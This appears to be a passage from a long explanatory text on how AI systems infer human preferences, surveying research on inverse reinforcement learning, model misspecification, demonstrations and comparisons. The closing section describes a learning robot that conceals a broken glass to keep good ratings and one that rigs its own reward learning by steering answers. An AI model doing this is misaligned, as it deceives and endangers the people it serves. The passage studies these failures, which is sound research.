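People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. A designer might assume, for example, that what Alice says after a good night's sleep is better evidence of her wishes than what she buys at midnight.

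Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, examine one such assumption, that a person may act badly at first but improves with experience. In one version, her average regret shrinks towards zero, and in another, her behaviour approaches the Boltzmann rule. They prove that some methods can then learn her reward with guarantees, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

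A model can also learn how wishes relate to behaviour from cases where the wishes are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, its inferences are as good as the evidence allows, even if the behaviour is irrational or consists of gestures. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations permitted. The method assumes that people behave the same way during training and use, instead of making an assumption about how rational they are.

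Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that designers will never fully eliminate ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They add that the remaining ambiguity matters less for imitating someone than for finding out what she wants.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could pay people to pursue assigned goals, use some tasks to learn how those people act and answer questions, and then test whether behaviour or answers better reveal the goals in unfamiliar tasks. If answers were more reliable when people were tired, hurried or new to a task, a robot would have good reason to trust them over behaviour in those conditions. But people may pursue their own wishes differently from goals they are paid to pursue, and researchers have no independent record of those wishes with which to check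 the results. Applying the results to Alice's own preferences would still require a normative assumption.

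## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Any model of how Alice's wishes lead to her behaviour will be somewhat wrong. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning can mistake her habits and errors for wishes, and a robot that asks questions can misread her answers. A cooperative robot can also misjudge whether she is trying to teach it.

### Mistaking doing for teaching

Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on Alice's lawn. Two equally short routes lead to her gate, one over the grass and one along the pavement, and the robot sees her take one. If she minds people walking on the grass, she takes the pavement. If she doesn't mind and is just going to the gate, she picks a route at random. If she doesn't mind and wants the robot to know, she walks on the grass.

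The example comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which calls a robot *literal* if it assumes she is just walking and *pedagogic* if it assumes she is teaching it. Both robots start with a 50% chance that she doesn't mind. If she takes the pavement, the literal robot lowers that chance to one third, while the pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

Now suppose crossing the lawn later would be worth 3 to Alice if she doesn't mind and −1 if she does. The literal robot always crosses, since a one-third chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it saw her cross.

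| Robot | Alice | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Teaching | 1.50 |
| Literal | Teaching | 1.00 |
| Literal | Just walking | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic | Just walking | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order, with ties allowed, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff.

The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one when the person is teaching, because it is the best response to a teacher. A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who isn't teaching, because she has adapted her behaviour to that robot. The literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one when the person isn't teaching, because it is the best response to her. So a robot that mistakes plain action for teaching does no better than one that mistakes teaching for plain action.

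To test this on real people, Milli and Dragan used data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, so the robot had to guess which of eight possible reward functions was right from a participant's moves. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one even with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly.

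Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 per cent of participants. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

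The pedagogic robot didn't guess any better with a model that blended teaching and doing, even though that model predicted people's moves much better. Milli and Dragan show that a better predictive model can even make inference worse. In their example, one model gives nine observed acts four times the probability that another does, but the second gives a higher probability to the true objectives behind those acts, about 0.15 compared with 0.125. This happens because the robot assumes that two objectives are equally common when one of them accounts for six of the nine acts, and the less accurate model happens to compensate for that error.

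These results count against designing a robot on the assumption that people will teach it, but not against teaching itself. Teaching also brought most of the benefit in Malik and colleagues' cooking game. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach, which may mean making them simpler.

### How small errors become large ones

A literal robot can still be wrong about how people act when they are not teaching. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model tolerates with unlimited data. A robot that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. If it needs only a best policy, it will find one as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. If it needs to rank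 all policies correctly, it can be wrong about β, the person's reliability, but about nothing else.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. This is a problem because designers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate note. The two expected a slightly wrong value to do only slight damage, but proved in their next paper that it can do a lot.

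In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee an error smaller than 0.5.

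The example of the flat with the kettle shows why. Walking to the kitchen was worth −1 to Alice and tea was worth 10, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the trip was worth 8, compared with 5 for water. Suppose instead that she hates the walk and loves the tea.

| Walk | Tea | Trip at 0.9 | Trip at 0.89 | Trip at 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| −91 | 110 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
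| −352 | 400 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −12.0 |

In the last row, an Alice who discounts at 0.89 drinks the water. A robot that assumes she discounts at 0.9 concludes that the trip would be worth only 4 at that discount factor, when it would be worth 8. Large enough rewards will reverse the order however close the two discount factors are. But the first row more plausibly describes somebody making tea, and there the error is harmless. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

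Mistakes about the effects of actions can be just as damaging. In another of their examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, where every step goes straight, the first makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

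The most general of the theorems is that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good inference if the observed policy is even slightly off. If Alice barely prefers one option to another, her behaviour is almost random, and a tiny disturbance can make a slight liking look like a slight dislike. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out along every route and leave her almost indifferent between the routes.

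Hong and Bhatia are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They too found that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better models would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is obscure and may not hold in ordinary cases, and that another, that a single reward fits the data best, usually fails. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two tiny rewards can be numerically close but rank everything in opposite orders.

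Asking avoids some of these errors. If Alice chooses between a cup of tea and a glass of water, and would get either one immediately, her choice involves no discounting. If the robot shows her two complete trajectories, it doesn't have to guess what she thought would happen. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other kinds of data.

### Mistakes that help

Systematic mistakes can make a person easier to understand if the robot knows what kind of mistakes they are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, convinced that they controlled chance events, or biased in other ways. They used simulations partly because nobody can assign a bias to a real person.

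In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whether or not she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged normally if she didn't care much about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared a lot. The robot started with four equally likely reward functions, an uncertainty of 1.39 on the researchers' scale. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced that by 0.004, compared with 0.70 for the most short-sighted one.

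In small, randomly generated decision problems, a biased person revealed more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one at some strength of every bias except one. The exception was a bias that shrinks large gains and losses and weights losses differently from gains.

These gains came from robots with a correct model of the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume ordinary Boltzmann errors instead, its estimate of the person's preferences was often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting belief. One simulated person walked to a small nearby reward because she didn't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot assumed she had noticed both and concluded that the larger one couldn't be worth much more to her.

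An approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, a robot given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one using the Boltzmann assumption. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. A designer who knows that people neglect the distant future may therefore not need to know exactly how they neglect it.

The alternative is to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to reproduce how a demonstrator plans, biases included. This could estimate the reward better than a wrong assumption did. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about people's biases.

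*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* takes a similar approach. The designer must still list the possible biases and describe them with a few unknown numbers. The assistant estimates these numbers, along with the reward, from how the person responds to its advice. In simulation, this assistant outperformed one that ignored biases.

### Why more data might not be enough

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* considers a system that infers a user's preferences from what she says and does, perhaps asking her questions, and tries to satisfy them. Christiano grants that researchers can start building such systems now. But he argues that even the "easy" version of the inference problem, in which the system has infinite computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, is unsolved.

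To imitate Alice, a system only needs to predict accurately what she will do. To do better than she does, it also has to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and it can't learn that from more accurate prediction. A perfect model of her evenings would predict that she stays up until two, but not whether she wants to. Researchers usually add an explicit model of error, such as the Boltzmann rule, and the results then depend on that model. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards formalizes this point.

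The argument applies to Alice's answers as well as her actions. It is more serious for a system meant to improve on her judgement across her whole life than for one that makes drinks, where people broadly agree on what counts as a mistake.

### What people compare when they compare

The usual model of comparisons assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), argue that people instead judge how well the system acted, given where it started. In their model, what matters is the clip's regret:

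$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

V* is the most reward anyone could still earn from a state. The formula as written is for a world without chance events and ignores discounting.

Suppose a robot is bringing Alice tea, which is worth 10 on arrival, and each step costs 1. In one clip, the robot starts five steps from her table and takes three steps towards it. In another, it starts one step away and takes three steps in the wrong direction. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that she is equally likely to prefer either. The first clip has no regret, because the robot did the best it could. The second has a regret of 6, three for the steps in the wrong direction and three for the steps needed to undo them. If she chooses by regret with β = 1, she prefers the first clip 99.8 per cent of the time.

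Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model, and that rewards learned with it led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't. Their model also fits the behaviour of Christiano and colleagues' judges in Enduro, who favoured clips showing progress towards passing a car.

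The regret model requires people to know roughly what the best possible behaviour would have been, and somebody who has never seen a robot do a backflip may not know that.

A designer can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring people's comparisons closer to whichever model the algorithm assumed. They showed some participants the quantities that the model uses, trained others to follow it, and changed the wording of the question for a third group. All three interventions had significant effects. People with the same wishes can therefore answer differently when the question is worded differently, so a designer who ignores the wording may learn the wrong reward. Asking also has an advantage over watching here, because a robot that only watches can't get people to behave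 more like its model of them.

### When people are still finding out what they like

So far Alice has known what she wants, even if she was bad at getting it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn what she wants. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between options, such as slot machines, whose average rewards she doesn't know. In the assistive version, Alice suggests an option in each round, and the robot picks that option or another. She then experiences the result, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

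If the person already knew what she liked and suggested the best option more often than any other, the robot could pick whatever she had suggested most often. Its total expected regret would then stay bounded no matter how long they played.

That rule can fail if she is still learning. Suppose Alice knows that tea is worth 0.5 to her, but doesn't know that a cup of coffee would be worth 1 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. If her first coffee is bad, she may ask for tea from then on. The robot assumes she knows her own taste, so it serves tea forever, and she gets 0.3 less a day on average than she would from coffee.

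Chan and colleagues proved that the robot can avoid this if the person most often suggests the option that has been best so far. The robot should have her keep trying every option, including ones she would have given up on, but less and less often. Otherwise it should follow her most common suggestion. The share of rounds in which they don't pick the best option then shrinks towards zero.

They also found that a person who learns badly on her own can be easier to help than one who learns well. For example, a person using the simple *win-stay-lose-shift* strategy repeats the last option if it was good and otherwise switches to another at random. On her own, she never settles on one option, because even the best one sometimes disappoints her. But a robot helping her can tell from her next suggestion whether the last option was good. If it served coffee and she suggests coffee again, the coffee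 was good. The robot can therefore use the best known method for choosing what to serve next, as if it had seen the results directly.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulated games with 50 rounds and four options. With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best player had without help. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward of five kinds of learner.

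| How the person learns | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

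A robot that ignored the person's learning did harm in four of the five cases. Assuming some kind of learning, even the wrong kind, was usually better, though a robot that assumed the wrong kind could still do harm. The nearly optimal learner had little to gain, and the small loss in her first column occurs because the robot was imperfectly trained.

What matters is how much her suggestions reveal. If the robot is to pick a worse option with probability of at most f when there are N to choose from, her suggestions must contain at least

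$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 drinks and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits. In the simulations, the strategies that revealed more in the first five rounds generally led to lower regret with help.

Alice could reveal just as much with an arbitrary code, such as suggesting tea whenever the last drink was good and coffee whenever it was bad, whichever drink it was. Hadfield-Menell concludes in his thesis that purely communicative strategies like this can be optimal, but that they do arbitrarily badly if the two sides use different codes. If the robot had the code backwards, it would search for the drink she liked least. Win-stay-lose-shift is safer, because even a robot that takes the suggestions at face value will sometimes serve her something she likes. Both strategies also depend on the robot being able to overrule her. When Chan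 and colleagues made the players take turns, so that her suggestions took effect, she could miss out on a good drink by sending a signal, and win-stay-lose-shift became much less appealing.

All these learners were simulated, and real people may not follow any of the five strategies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later gave guarantees for inferring a learner's reward that don't depend on one strategy, but the learner must still improve in a particular way.

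### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a robot that allowed for Alice's learning would be looking for a fixed reward that she eventually discovers. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this is the wrong target. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Some values may have no common scale, so no reward function could represent them all. Rational choice theory covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

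Some of these objections have replies within reward learning. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, which would include fairness, promises and the kind of person she wants to become. Researchers can also let the reward change over time, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* does. Neither reply deals with values that can't be compared, since a reward function still assigns each of them a number.

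An assistant with standards for its role would still have to learn about individuals, such as whether Alice wants tea. If it learned those standards from what people say and do, it could misread them in all the ways described above. But standards could help when Alice's wishes conflict over time. Suppose she asks the robot not to let her order takeaways on weeknights, and on Tuesday she tells it to order one. A reward function fitted to both requests can weigh one against the other, but it doesn't determine whether her earlier or later request has authority.

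## How much each kind of evidence teaches for the effort it costs

Learning from Alice may take up her time, however accurate the robot's model of her is. She could spend the same half hour either showing the robot how to do a job or answering its questions. If the robot can learn by watching what she already does, such as making tea, it takes none of her time. But nobody would steer a robot's arm across a kitchen except to teach it, so someone has to set aside time for that demonstration.

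### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose the robot is learning how high above the table Alice wants it to carry her cup, and it considers 16 heights equally likely. If she steers the arm along the right path, she picks one of the 16, which gives the robot four bits of information. A comparison gives at most one bit, so the robot would need at least four comparisons to learn as much. If her path also shows which of 16 speeds, 16 tilts and 16 distances from her laptop she wants, the robot would need at least 16 comparisons to match that one demonstration.

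This assumes that she can make the arm do what she intends. Suppose she gets the height right only half the time, and otherwise ends up at one of the other 15 heights at random. Her demonstration then gives the robot 1.05 bits about height, hardly more than her answer to one easy comparison would. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues point out that the controls people use to steer robots are often imprecise, and that many of these controls can't move all the robot's joints independently.

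Comparisons are quick by contrast. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* assumes that a person can make 750 an hour, or about one every five seconds. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the maximum is 750 bits an hour, and the paper estimates the real figure at a few hundred.

### Drivers who want a different driver

People can also demonstrate a task fluently and still teach the wrong thing. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so students wouldn't recognise their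 own driving.

Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. Overall, the styles people preferred were significantly more defensive than the way they drove (p = 0.012), so a car that had learned a reward from their driving would have been too aggressive for many of them. But the difference was significant in only two of the tasks, and in one of the others people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

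Asking people how the car should drive might not have worked either. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. Someone could sincerely answer "like me" and get a ride she disliked. The researchers learned what people wanted by letting them experience several styles and rate them, which is closer to a comparison than to an interview. The simulator didn't move, and it offered only four styles, so some people may have wanted one that wasn't available.

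### Asking for the reason

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, which shares several authors with the driving study, tried to get more out of each comparison. After choosing between two drives, the person also says which feature was most responsible for her choice, such as speed or distance from other cars. The probability that she names feature f is

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(\xi_A) - \Phi_f(\xi_B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(\xi_A) - \Phi_i(\xi_B)|\big)}$$

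where Φ_f adds up feature f over a whole drive and θ_f is its weight in her reward. She is most likely to name a feature that matters to her and differs a lot between the two drives. The study used seven features, so her second answer could add up to 2.8 bits to the one bit from the comparison.

Ten students answered 20 questions of each kind. The researchers then showed them how each learned reward would make the car drive in ten new situations. The students chose the drive learned from the richer questions 74 per cent of the time.

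A pilot study suggested that people also make better comparisons when they have to give a reason. Their estimated reliability β was 5.65 when they were asked for a reason and 1.6 when they weren't. If one drive is better by one unit of reward, a person with the higher β would choose it 99.6 per cent of the time, and a person with the lower β 83 per cent. Giving a reason may have made people think harder. But the two methods also picked different questions, and the one that asked for reasons tended to pick pairs of drives that differed in very few features, which are easier to compare.

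The study gave both methods the same number of questions but didn't equalize the time spent answering them. Richer questions take longer to answer, so the study doesn't establish that they provide more information per minute.

### Using both

The Atari study combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine games. The system first imitated recordings of an expert player, then improved using comparisons between clips of its own play. One version also generated comparisons without asking anybody, by counting any clip of the expert as better than a clip of the system's early attempts.

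Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in eight of the nine games. It also did much better than comparisons alone in four of them. In two of those four, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. Rewards in those two games are rare and hard to find by chance, so clips of an untrained player contain almost nothing worth comparing. Demonstrations get the system to the parts of the game where a person's judgement is useful.

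Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The saving was larger in Qbert, where about 84 minutes of expert play and 1,133 comparisons gave better results than 6,800 comparisons alone. At 750 comparisons an hour, the combination takes about three hours of human time, while the comparisons alone take about nine.

Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that used the game's score. When the researchers hired people to make the comparisons instead, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in three. In Pong, for example, people rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the system sometimes gained reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. Poor demonstrations also did harm. In the racing game Enduro, a system that learned from comparisons alone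 scored about 1,600 points, and adding demonstrations from an expert who averaged only 641 made it worse.

Palan and colleagues taught robots with far fewer demonstrations. Their robot forms a rough estimate of the reward from one demonstration, then refines it with comparisons it chooses. In simulation, they counted how many comparisons a robot needed to learn as much without a demonstration.

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons without a demonstration |
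| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. More demonstrations didn't always help, and with the robot arm, three were worse than one. The researchers say this is because good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

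A robot can also use questions to correct a poor demonstration. In one version of the method, the person ranks two new trajectories and her original demonstration, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. When the first demonstration of driving was poor, the robot learned more from ten of these questions than from 25 that left the demonstration out.

Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the arm's performance higher when they had used comparisons, and they preferred to teach that way in future (p = 0.02 for both). With demonstrations alone, the learned reward sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the box that the arm didn't try to reach the goal when the box was closer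 than it had been in training.

People did not find the mixed method easier, even though many had struggled to steer the arm. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so 15 comparisons meant about 11 minutes of waiting. In later experiments, the researchers avoided this delay by choosing from a list of 500,000 questions prepared in advance.

### Why the demonstration comes first

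*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that starting with demonstrations teaches the robot at least as much as starting with questions.

Suppose the robot wants to know the longest detour Alice would want it to take to avoid her rug. The answer could be anything from 0 to 10 metres, and Alice never makes mistakes. She will demonstrate a detour of six metres, and the robot can ask her one question.

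| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Range left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question, then demonstration | It asks about 5 metres and learns that the limit is above 5 | Her demonstration shows that the limit is at least 6 | 4 metres |
| Demonstration, then question | Her demonstration shows that the limit is at least 6 | It asks about 8 metres and learns which side of 8 the limit is on | 2 metres |

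When the question comes first, much of what it reveals is something the demonstration would have shown anyway. When it comes second, the robot can aim it at what the demonstration left open. In terms of information gain, the argument for a single question is

$$I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; c^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; \tilde c \mid D)$$

where D is the demonstration, c* is the answer to the question that the robot picks after seeing it, and c̃ is the answer to the question that it would have picked before. The first term is the same on both sides because Alice gives the same demonstration in either case. The second term is at least as large on the left because the robot chose that question as the most informative one given D. The argument is less secure for a series of questions picked one at a time, since the best next question may not be the start of the best series.

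In simulation, the order of the demonstration and the questions made a small but consistent difference. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more, especially during the first few questions. Developers also usually train chatbots on example answers first and comparisons afterwards.

The proof assumes that Alice's demonstration doesn't depend on what the robot has asked. If she can tell from its questions that it is unsure about her laptop, she might deliberately steer the cup past the laptop. That demonstration could teach the robot more than the one she would have given at the start. The case for putting demonstrations first is therefore strongest for recorded behaviour, which can't be affected by the robot's questions. It is weaker when the person neglects something in her demonstration, as in Merker and colleagues' coffee task.

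### Short lessons and long ones

The best kind of evidence may also depend on how much of it the robot will get. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, published by Ali Larian and colleagues in July 2026, compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The feedback comes from a simulated teacher who knows the true reward and never makes mistakes, and the researchers measure how many possible rewards still fit that feedback.

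With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest possible rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, and demonstrations came third, behind corrections.

Suppose Alice likes tea best, then coffee, then water. If all three are available and she makes tea, that one demonstration shows that she prefers tea to both of the others, which would take two comparisons to learn. But if she never makes mistakes, she will make tea every time, and the robot will never learn whether she prefers coffee to water. It will need to know that when the tea runs out, and it could learn it from a third comparison. In general, a flawless demonstrator shows only that the best trajectory is better than the alternatives from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two trajectories.

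Larian and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback in a small grid. One demonstration left only a narrow range of rewards, and further demonstrations hardly reduced it. With comparisons, the range started wide and took 15 to 20 questions to become about as narrow.

This count treats a demonstration and a comparison as taking equal effort. If a demonstration took one minute and a comparison took five seconds, comparisons would catch up in less than two minutes. With a clumsy robot arm, where a demonstration might take several attempts, comparisons could be ahead before the first demonstration was finished.

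The choice of feedback often mattered more than its type. Larian and colleagues' method first picks the environments that can reveal most about the reward, then picks the most informative feedback within them. With every type of feedback, this method led to almost no regret in new environments, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback often left substantial regret. In a grid with patches of lava, randomly chosen emergency stops taught more than randomly chosen comparisons of routes. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A robot that chooses its own questions can't do quite this well, because the simulated teacher that chose the feedback already knew the reward.

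Larian and colleagues also cite recent methods for learning from several kinds of feedback together, including those of Mehta and Losey (2024) and Metz and colleagues (2025). Those methods focus on how a robot should interpret mixed feedback rather than on which feedback a teacher should give.

### Showing and telling

A person can also just explain what she wants. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation with demonstration in a two-player game. The learner moved around a screen collecting objects. Some gained a point and others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. There were eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. In the simplest version a single feature determined an object's value,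 and in the harder ones it depended on combinations of features.

In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed all ten rounds. Learners then said which of the eight kinds of object were good. Learners who had received messages were more accurate overall, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple. For instance, if a teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad.

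To find out why language worked better, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment, completed by 284 pairs, in which some teachers could not see the objects' colours, shapes or fills. These teachers still knew which objects were good, but had to describe them by position, such as "top left". Hiding the features made teaching by language much worse but hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Even with the simplest rules, learners who received messages from these teachers scored lower than learners who watched demonstrations. Language can state a general rule directly, but only if both people can see the features it mentions, whereas a learner watching a demonstration has to work out the rule from examples.

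About three-quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score, so most teachers taught by doing the task as well as possible, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, by contrast, people who were showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing it. Players in the newer game had only eight seconds to move, which may have left little time for detours.

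Precise language can still leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could see everything named the most valuable objects right away but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern with simulated teachers and learners. Demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language for hard ones.

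If Alice wants hot drinks kept away from electronics unless they are switched off and covered, she can say so in a few seconds. Demonstrating it would take many trips, and the robot might learn only to avoid her laptop. But telling the robot helps only if it can recognise electronics and tell whether they are switched off. Few robots could do that when researchers ran the Atari and robot-arm experiments, so demonstrations and comparisons were the practical options. Language models have since made explanation a serious alternative. In the 2025 study of comparative language feedback, robots learned faster from people's remarks than from their comparisons.

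### What a fair test would need

Ibarz and colleagues compared their methods by the human time each took, but they calculated that time from fixed rates, and a program made most of the preference comparisons. Palan and colleagues had the same people teach a real robot in two ways, neither of which used comparisons alone, and judge what it did afterwards. But they chose the number of demonstrations and comparisons so that a simulated learner would do equally well either way, and they did not match the time each way took.

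In a fairer test, each participant would spend half an hour on each method, in random order. The methods would include demonstrations, comparisons, explanations and a mixture of all three. Practising with the controls and waiting for the next question would count towards the half hour. Participants would then judge the robot's behaviour in situations they hadn't taught, without knowing which method had produced it. They would judge it in the role they would have in real use, so someone who had taught a car by driving it would judge it as a passenger.

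Researchers should measure more than how well the robot predicts people's answers, since that measure alone would favour methods that train it on answers. The tasks should include some that people can easily demonstrate and some that they can hardly demonstrate at all. Researchers should also repeat the test with five minutes and several hours of teaching, because Larian and colleagues' results suggest that the best method for a short lesson may not be the best for a long one.

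## Whether the learner gains by influencing the person

Alice's robot does her chores and talks to her while it learns from her, so it can change what she does and says. If it earns reward when she sounds pleased, it can earn more by making her sound pleased, whether or not she is better off.

Suppose the robot breaks a glass while the person is out and can't find all the splinters. If it tells her, she puts on shoes but gives the robot a poor rating for the day. If it keeps quiet, she gives it a good rating and may cut her foot. A robot that maximises her ratings therefore keeps quiet, while one that maximises her true reward tells her, because a cut foot matters to her whatever rating she gave. The second robot treats a rating only as evidence of what she wants, and a good rating is poor evidence when she doesn't know about the glass.

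Bayes' rule gives the second robot some protection against fooling itself. In the tea-or-coffee example, one answer moved its belief that she prefers tea from 0.50 to either 0.88 or 0.12. The two answers were equally likely, so the average was still 0.50, and the robot couldn't expect asking to move its belief in a direction it chose. If it hides the coffee before asking, she will say "tea" whatever her taste, so its belief should stay at 0.50. The protection fails if the robot foresees that answer but still updates as if she had chosen freely. Hiding the coffee will then raise its belief to 0.88, and the robot gains from this if tea is easier to make.

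### Learning that can be rigged

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of failure precisely. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines which reward function the child adopts. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, yielding 10 while the doctor's yields 1.

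Let h be everything the learner has done and seen, and let P(R | h) be the probability that its learning process then gives to reward function R. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it ends up with,

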